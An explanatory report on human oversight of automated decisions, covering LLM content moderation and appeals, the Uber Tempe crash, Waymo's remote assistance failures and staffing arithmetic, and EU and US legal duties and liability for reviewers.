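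Alipour and colleagues had data on disagreements between human moderators. They tested six models on 24,000 Reddit cases, half of which had ended in removal, and scored them with macro-F1, on which guessing would get about 0.5. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that only people had handled, without dispute, and 0.59 on cases where a person had reversed a bot. On cases where people had disagreed with each other, it scored 0.51, little better than guessing.

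The models also did surprisingly poorly on undisputed cases, given the Bluesky results. One reason may be that they saw the comment, the community's description and its rules, but not the surrounding conversation. About 40% of comments in the logs were there because moderators had reviewed a whole thread, so the text of such a comment may not show why it was removed. Reddit communities also have their own rules and habits, whereas Bluesky applies one definition of rudeness to everyone. Both results may be right for their own platforms, because software can match people on simple questions about a post's wording and still fail when the answer depends on who is speaking to whom.

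### Appeals decided by software

YouTube tells users that a person will review a decision if they appeal. It is less clear whether Meta does the same. Meta said in a March announcement that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin reports that the company also planned to give AI more power over appeals. She describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for fraud, and a week after she appealed, it sent what Constantin describes as an automated rejection, telling her that it would delete the accounts and she could not appeal again. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

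An automated appeal can correct an error, since the user can add an explanation that the first system never saw, and a better model may be checking a worse one's decision. But if the same model or a similar one decides the appeal, it will probably repeat the mistake, because language models' errors are strongly correlated. Software also can't detect some relevant facts from a post, such as whether the account was hacked. Hackers had seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth celebration in New York, before Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the New York Times intervened.

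Automating appeals also makes the reversal rate a less reliable measure of errors. A falling rate is at least a hint that first decisions have improved if people decide the appeals, but if software decides them, the rate can also fall because the second system reaches the same decisions as the first. Software that rejected every appeal would produce a reversal rate of zero, however many first decisions were wrong. In its 2020 post, YouTube described human review as necessary for both training and checking its software. Meta's models were trained partly on people's decisions on appeals, so fewer such decisions would mean less new training material.

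EU law gives users some right to human review of complaints (see the section on legal duties). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions does not meet the requirements of the Digital Services Act.

A single human appeal can also correct many decisions at once. The Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's decisions, describes one of its early cases in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. A nudity classifier had removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta followed the board's advice to improve how its software reads text in images, and in 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would otherwise have removed. The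 board doesn't report how many of them the reviewers left up.

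## Incident reports on safety drivers and remote assistants

Unlike crash rates, official reports on single incidents can sometimes show what happened between a car and the person responsible for it, because investigators compare the car's logs with video, phone records or the questions the car sent. In Tempe, Arizona, a safety driver was looking away when her car's software failed to recognise a pedestrian. In Austin, Texas, a remote assistant gave a stopped car a wrong answer, and the car acted on it. In San Francisco, so many cars sent requests for help at once that the remote assistants couldn't keep up.

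### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Just before 10 p.m., an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, and a paid safety driver sat at the wheel. The timings below come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
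|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
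| 1.2 s | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second wait | Looking down |
| 1 s | Waits | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switches off | Turns the wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop but never correctly predicted her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement to base a prediction on. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers said they routinely encountered them and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

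Uber built in the one-second wait because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently and unnecessarily. If avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking, the software delayed that braking while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over. After the wait, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

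Uber had therefore made the safety driver responsible for emergencies, but the car gave no signal when the wait began. Under this deferral rule, the most urgent decisions passed to the driver without warning. An alert would probably have come too late, since drivers in experiments take 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Immediate braking by the car would have helped more. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began, and full braking on that road would have stopped it in about 21. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the actual speed of 39 miles per hour.

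### The driver and the company

The driver's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same street during her first lap of the route. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her.

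The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. In a police visibility test four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing by the road from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally notice a pedestrian. Still, investigators found nothing that would have blocked the driver's view.

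The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also lists Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and poor assessment of risk as contributing. (Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing are on the list too. The next section covers the criminal case.) Uber had removed several other protections before the crash:

- **The car's own emergency braking.** Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation,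 also found that the system avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.
- **A second person.** Until autumn 2017, each test car also carried someone who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave that job to the driver, who used a tablet, which let the company run more cars. The driver then sometimes had to look away from the road to do her job, and nobody sat beside her to notice a phone.
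- **Checks on the drivers.** A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and fired nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this driver's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times and received a performance award.

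The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means watching a machine too little because it seldom fails. This is close to Bainbridge's argument, but she also chose to stream a show, whereas attention can drift even when someone is trying to watch. The 18 other cases suggest that drivers made this choice often enough for Uber to have expected it. Uber couldn't say how many recordings its supervisors had checked, so nobody can calculate what share of drivers used their phones.

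Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles per hour, after making changes that mostly reduced its reliance on one person's attention. It put two people in each car again and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away and sends a report to a supervisor. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and stopped its software from discarding an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

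### Austin, 12 January 2026

In Tempe the person did nothing until it was too late. In Austin a person answered the car's question, and the answer was wrong.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While the Waymo waited, another car passed in the lane to its right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and no one was hurt.

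This account comes from the NTSB, which calls it preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. The account doesn't explain why the assistant said no. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and someone unsure about either might have answered no to both. The assistant may also have seen other drivers passing and assumed the signals were off. Both explanations are guesses until investigators publish what was on the assistant's screen and how long the assistant looked at it.

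The car had stopped correctly before requesting review, and the review replaced that decision with a wrong one. A person at the scene might not have done better, since five human drivers illegally passed the same bus.

### The same violation without an assistant

Waymo's cars had earlier passed stopped school buses for a different reason, a software fault. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the fault appeared in a release dated 20 August 2025. A car would stop or slow for a bus, then move out of the way because its software had wrongly classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. It updated the 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

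The Austin incident happened eight weeks after that update. A bus camera would record much the same violation whether the car's own software or an assistant's answer had made it move, and investigators would need the car's logs to tell which. Fixing the software wouldn't prevent an assistant from misreading a picture.

Later events suggest that the recall did not solve the problem. In March 2026 the NTSB began investigating another Waymo that had passed an Austin school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NHTSA opened a further investigation on 6 November, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). It covers 2,895 cars and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete,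 according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, but those totals don't show how many followed a request to a remote assistant.

The NTSB still marked its Austin findings as preliminary in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

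### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three weeks before the Austin incident, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

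City officials described the effects at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve a car in person at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The surge also slowed answers on the telephone line that Waymo runs for emergency crews, who were calling to get cars moved.

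Nothing in these accounts suggests that the assistants gave wrong answers. The cars' software also worked roughly as Waymo had designed it to. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

A simple condition determines whether assistants can keep up. Suppose a fleet has *N* cars, each car sends *r* requests an hour, and each request takes an assistant *h* hours to handle. The requests that arrive in an hour then contain *N* × *r* × *h* hours of work, which is also the average number of assistants they keep busy. With *S* assistants on duty, the backlog will grow unless

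*N* × *r* × *h* < *S*

For Waymo, *S* was about 70 and *N* about 3,000 in February 2026. The company doesn't publish *r* or *h*, so the table assumes that all 3,000 cars are on the road and that each request takes 30 seconds.

| Requests per car per hour | Requests per hour | Assistants busy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 |
| 2.8 | 8,400 | 70 |
| 6 | 18,000 | 150 |

The limit is 2.8 requests per car per hour, or one every 21 minutes. If each request takes a minute instead, the limit falls to 1.4.

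At six requests an hour, 18,000 arrive and the assistants can handle only 8,400. The backlog would at first grow by 160 requests a minute. It wouldn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. It would level off once only 1,400 cars were still driving, since 1,400 cars sending six requests an hour produce exactly the 8,400 that the assistants can handle. Another 70 cars would be getting an answer, and the remaining 1,530 would be standing still for about 11 minutes each time they asked. (That figure's closeness to the 1,500 stalled cars in San Francisco is a coincidence. The request rate is invented, and Waymo's fleet was spread over several cities.)

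So a rise in requests alone can take a fleet from normal service to half its cars standing still, with no change in the software or the staff.

### Why requests arrive together

If cars needed help at unrelated times and each made one request per hour, 70 assistants would be more than enough. An average of 25 would be busy, with a standard deviation of about five, so all 70 would almost never be busy at once. A company that looked only at ordinary days could reasonably conclude that it had far too many assistants.

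A power cut makes the requests arrive together because every car runs the same software and faces the same unusual situation. If one car needs help at a dark traffic light, hundreds of others probably do too. This resembles the earlier problem of judges who make the same mistakes, except that here the shared weakness uses up the reviewers' time. Floods, large public events or a faulty software update could have the same effect.

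An outage can overwhelm the assistants even if it affects only part of the fleet. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 cars are in the dark area while the other 2,000 continue to send one request an hour. Those 2,000 keep about 17 assistants busy, leaving 53 for the cars in the outage. Those cars will exceed that capacity if each sends more than 6.4 requests an hour. A car that reached a dark signal every minute would pass that rate by asking for help at about one signal in nine.

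Handling times probably rise at the same time. A remote assistant needs longer to judge a junction full of confused drivers than a line of cones, and a car that has waited several minutes may need a new answer because the traffic has changed. Both effects would make the backlog worse than the table shows.

### What Waymo and the city changed

Waymo says it is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That reduces *r*, and the benefit is immediate. But it also means that cars decide more of these cases alone, while other drivers are behaving unpredictably. Whether this adds errors depends on how often the assistants had been correcting the cars' plans rather than confirming them, which Waymo hasn't published.

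At the hearing, the company apologised and described more training for the staff who answer its emergency line and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Such a system can get a car out of an ambulance's way sooner, but it doesn't increase how many requests the staff can handle. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say what its ratio of assistants to cars was, how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

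The city has changed less so far. Officials said removing stalled cars was not the job of emergency crews, and Waymo agreed it had relied on them too much. City supervisors asked the company to work with local agencies, which have a federal grant to plan communication and coordination in major emergencies.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Like Waymo, other autonomous vehicle companies keep their request rates private. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office, which received replies until late March, reported that none of the seven would disclose how often remote assistants step in. Without that number, outsiders can't apply the staffing condition to any of them.

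The companies were somewhat more open about the delay on the connection between car and remote assistant. The senator's office published these figures for the one-way delay, in milliseconds.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US assistants | 150 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, overseas assistants | 250 | – |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 | – |
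| Motional, assistant to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The senator's office considers the longer delays a serious risk, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 35 miles per hour travels 4.7 metres in that time. But the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An assistant who needs several seconds to study a scene adds far more delay than the network does, and a car that has already stopped can usually wait. Network delay matters more when the remote person steers, as Tesla's staff can, but Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

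About half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, including some in the Philippines, the company has confirmed. Those overseas must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo argues that network quality matters more than distance, though its overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one. A foreign licence or a slow connection, which the senator's office asks about, seems unlikely to explain the mistake in Austin. The assistant was in Michigan, where the average delay would have been about 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still. A missing American licence can't be ruled out, but the exemption Waymo described was for its overseas staff.

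### Whether a car can reject bad advice

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo said that its system can reject an assistant's suggestions. The senator's office replied that the Waymo in Austin followed an assistant's wrong answer and broke the law.

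The companies' claim is plausible for some kinds of advice. If an assistant proposes a path through a parked lorry, the car's sensors can detect the lorry and the car can reject the path. Waymo says in its recall filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a stopped bus. But nothing was in the way in Austin. The mistake was about what the bus's signals meant, and the car had asked because it wasn't sure. A car needs better evidence of its own to reject an answer, and if it had that evidence, it would have little reason to ask.

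A more cautious rule could help with questions like this one. The car could stay stopped until two assistants independently say that the bus's signals are off, or until the car's cameras detect that the stop arm has folded away. Waiting unnecessarily behind a school bus does little harm. But asking two people doubles the work per request, so a company would have to reserve the rule for rare and dangerous situations. The rule would also have been disastrous when traffic signals went dark in San Francisco.

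Several companies also said their cars pull over or reach some other safe state if an assistant doesn't answer in time. The senator's office points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without help. In San Francisco, many cars stopped in traffic lanes.

### Failures without a count of successes

Incident reports are the best evidence of how a failure happens. They include details that crash rates and insurance claims leave out, such as Uber's one-second wait and the remote assistant's role in the Michigan case. A single well-documented case can also disprove a general claim, such as the claim that a car will always ignore unsafe advice.

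Incident reports are poor evidence of how often safety drivers and remote assistants fail. Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can investigate it. Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, but an assistant's wrong answer at an ordinary junction would probably leave no public trace. When NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation in October 2025, it was examining one incident but thought earlier ones were very likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

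Like the Autopilot crash files, incident reports leave out most of what reviewers do well. Uber's records of 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death include a case in which a safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, but none in which a driver avoided a crash altogether. When the reports do show people doing well, it is often after the incident. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

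To see why the missing successes matter, suppose that cars send 3,000 questions an hour and assistants answer one in a thousand wrong, making three errors an hour. If the cars would have been wrong 2% of the time without help, they would have made 60 errors an hour, so the assistants reduce errors by 57 an hour. If the cars would have been wrong only once in 3,000 times, the assistants increase errors from one an hour to three. In either case, an investigator who examined one of those three errors would find that a car asked a question, a person gave the wrong answer, and the car drove on.

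## Legal duties of human review and blame for errors

European law requires human review of some automated decisions, but none of the main provisions sets how many errors the reviewer has to catch. A company may therefore be able to comply even if its reviewer adds more errors than they remove. The law also determines who is responsible for the remaining errors, which can affect how a reviewer treats the machine's next decision.

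### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must let the person "obtain human intervention", put their point of view and contest the decision.

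Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves whatever the machine proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a decision might still fall under Article 22 if its reviewer approves nearly everything, though the court wasn't ruling on moderators or radiologists. A normal mammogram result that no radiologist had checked, as under AITIC's strategy, would probably count as solely automated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to spell out when such decisions are allowed. That proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026.

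Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Awareness is weak protection, though, since most people in the tissue-classification experiments noticed that the AI made mistakes and many still accepted its wrong answers.

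Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for standalone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Medical devices belong to the later group, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, so software that reads mammograms has until August 2028. Of the three fields, Article 14 mainly affects radiology, because the AI Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle rules and does not list ordinary content moderation as high-risk.

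Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide users' complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024. The rule covers only complaints, so a platform may automate every first decision. It also leaves some doubt about whether a person must read each complaint or only supervise the system that handles it. Meta's apparently automated rejection of the English teacher in Portugal would breach the rule if no qualified person had supervised the decision.

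### Drivers and remote assistants

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is on. Prosecutors generally can't charge the user-in-charge with offences that arise from how the car drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other things, such as insurance. A driver who supervises partial automation doesn't get this protection, because in law that person is still driving.

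The protection ends soon after the car requests a takeover. The user-in-charge has a set period to take control, and when it ends they are legally responsible as a driver, even if they have not touched the wheel. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the person to prepare. In the German insurers' simulator, most distracted drivers reached the controls several seconds before they checked the mirror. If regulators allowed only enough time to reach the controls, some people would become legally responsible before they understood what was happening on the road. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

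American proposals concentrate on remote assistants. On 31 March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published the results of its inquiry and announced a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report on the assistants' work. The reporting requirement could be the most useful part, since none of the seven companies would disclose how often its assistants step in.

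A separate House bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, had gone further through Congress by the summer. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe its contents in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The vote they report, 62 to 2 on 22 May, was only in the transport committee, and in mid-June the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

The bill covers driverless trucks and buses that cross state lines, so it would not apply to an ordinary robotaxi. It would require remote assistants to be "physically located within the United States", according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the limits on drivers' hours. A Level 3 truck would need a qualified person in the driver's seat. For Level 4 and 5 vehicles, the manufacturer would take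 on a human driver's duties while the system is engaged, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) analyses SB 1246, a state bill on robotaxis that would set requirements for remote assistants, local technicians and manual overrides, with civil penalties for companies that break them. A rule about where assistants are located would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, because that assistant was in Michigan. In San Francisco, there were too few assistants for the number of requests. The bill would address this by having an expert committee recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for. But a fixed ratio would protect a fleet only if it allowed for days when every vehicle needs help at once.

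### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks many rules requiring human oversight do harm. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

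His argument starts from the empirical claim that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and training or explanations don't dependably fix this. The policies nevertheless treat the person as the safeguard. An agency can then defend a faulty or controversial system by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, so a rule meant to restrain such systems makes them easier to adopt. The rule also shifts blame, because if the outcome is bad, the official who approved it looks responsible, while the company that sold the system and the managers who chose it can say they left the decision to a person.

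In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial program's risk scores when sentencing, partly because judges were free to disagree with the scores. The court required written warnings about the program's limits, but it had not measured whether judges could tell a wrong score from a right one.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

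Reviewers sometimes help, so the empirical claim is too strong if it means that they never do. In the pooled experiments, the person and machine together did better than the machine alone when the person was the better judge, and the arbitrators in London spared thousands of healthy women a needless recall. This objection doesn't defeat Green's proposal, which would require evidence about each arrangement and allow the ones that work. The claim that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt worse systems is harder to check. Testing it would require comparing similar agencies with and without such rules, but Green relies mainly on the policies themselves and on how officials and courts have used them.

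Testing oversight before launch is also difficult. To measure a reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points either way, an agency needs roughly 92 machine errors if the true rate is about 60%. A machine that is wrong 0.5% of the time takes about 18,400 decisions to make that many, and somebody has to establish the right answer in all of them. The agency could plant errors instead, but reviewers may behave differently if they notice the planted ones. The agency would also need to repeat the test after launch, since software, caseloads and reviewers' skills all change. These difficulties are reasons to budget properly for testing, because even an agency that finds it too expensive has no better way of knowing whether its reviewers reduce errors.

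### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Human review might be worth having even if it removes no errors. In *Platforms on the hook?*, Vargas Penagos (2025) lists reasons that legal scholars and human rights bodies give for involving people in content moderation. Besides correcting errors, a reviewer can respect the dignity of the person affected, explain the decision, be held accountable for it, and slow the system down or stop it in an emergency.

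The right to be heard is partly about accuracy, because a person appealing may know something the software can't detect. But many people would say that a user who loses an account is owed a hearing by somebody who can understand the explanation, even if hearings rarely changed the result, and we can't settle whether that is right by counting errors.

The ability to contest a decision matters most when a rule is open to interpretation. Vargas Penagos describes a video of a Pakistani politician who called in parliament for officials, himself included, to be hanged. Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement. Two moderators reached opposite conclusions, specialists decided it broke no rule, and the Oversight Board agreed with them. The case had no fixed right answer for a more accurate classifier to find. The process added a series of people who had to interpret the rule, and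 finally a published decision that others could criticise.

Somebody also has to be able to stop the system. This person watches for signs that the whole system is failing, such as thousands of wrongful bans in a day or cars stopped at dark traffic signals. They don't need to be better than the system at deciding individual cases.

Vargas Penagos reports that Griffin and Stallman (2024) question these reasons. They doubt the appeal to dignity because moderators work in poor conditions, and they think the Digital Services Act makes platforms accountable without needing an individual moderator. A badly designed review also serves none of these aims. A moderator with 20 seconds per post can't give anyone a hearing, and an official who never overrules the software gives people no real chance to contest the software's decisions.

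Green's criticism and this defence conflict less than they appear to. Hearings, reasons and emergency stops require people with time and authority at particular points, but they don't require a person to approve every decision, which is the kind of review the evidence supports least. A platform could automate most of its first decisions and still provide all three well, provided it spent some of the savings on appeals.

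### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe case

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in a complex automated system can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility for its failure despite having had limited control over it. The term compares that person, who shields the technology from blame, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argues, accounts that concentrated on operators' mistakes understated the role of system design.

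The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person to face criminal charges over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

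But Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down when an attentive driver could have begun to respond. A driver who killed somebody in an ordinary car under those circumstances could also expect to face charges, so her conviction alone doesn't show that she took the blame for somebody else's failure.

The criminal blame fell only on the driver, which fits Elish's account better. The NTSB also found fault with Uber, which had removed the second person from the car and disabled Volvo's emergency braking. But several people made those choices over many months, and each choice had some engineering or business reason behind it, so fault is much harder to prove there than in the case of one person looking down. Uber still faced some consequences, since it reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family and ended its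 testing in Arizona.

The British Act is meant to prevent this outcome for people who are allowed to stop watching the road, so it would have done little for Vasquez, whose job was to watch it.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

Radiologists face a similar problem in malpractice cases, because the software records what it advised. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 American adults a short description of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and the patient had suffered harm. They randomly varied what participants read about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

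| What the participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Compared with using no AI, overruling a correct flag raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by 17 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the AI agreed with the radiologist, the share fell by only 6 and 2 points, which could easily be chance. Participants were more lenient if they learned how often the software was wrong, at least in the brain bleed case. That seems reasonable, since a flag is much weaker evidence if half of all flags are false.

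An earlier experiment also found an advantage in following the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, a doctor who accepted the advice was judged more favorably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave no similar advantage.

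Real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the images and argue with each other, so the percentages won't apply in a courtroom. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned the version they read. Both of Bernstein's cases involve a missed disease, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through a biopsy.

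### Whether blame makes reviewers follow the machine

These verdicts would give a self-protective radiologist a reason to accept the software's flags. Suppose she orders more tests whenever the expected cost of a lawsuit over a missed disease is higher than a fixed cost of testing. If *p* is the chance of disease, *L* her expected loss if she misses it and *k* the cost of testing, she tests when

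*p* > *k*/*L*

Suppose that without AI she tests patients whose chance of a brain bleed is above 2%. If she is as likely to be sued as before but jurors side with the patient 72.9% of the time instead of 56.3%, *L* rises by 29% and her threshold falls to about 1.5%. She would then test some patients with a chance between 1.5% and 2% only because ignoring the AI's flag could count against her in court.

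Fear of a lawsuit pushes radiologists mainly toward acting on the software's flags, because dismissing one is risky. It shouldn't make them less careful with unflagged cases, since agreeing with software that found nothing gives them little protection. It might even have led the London arbitrators to recall some of the women whose cancers they dismissed, but also to recall many more healthy women.

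There is little direct evidence that reviewers behave this way. Radiologists in MASAI cleared most of the women whom the software rated riskiest, despite their instructions, so they were clearly willing to disagree with it. But Swedish patients usually get compensation through an insurance scheme that doesn't require them to prove a doctor's negligence, so Sweden is a poor place to study the effect of lawsuits. The London arbitrators were reading old cases, so they had nothing to fear from a mistake. A better test would compare how often radiologists overrule the same software in places with different liability rules.

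One laboratory study found that accountability can instead reduce errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than students who didn't. They had to answer for being wrong whichever way the aid had advised, which gave them a reason to check it. Bernstein's mock jurors, by contrast, punished a missed disease more severely if the radiologist had disagreed with the machine, which makes agreement the safer choice for a reviewer.

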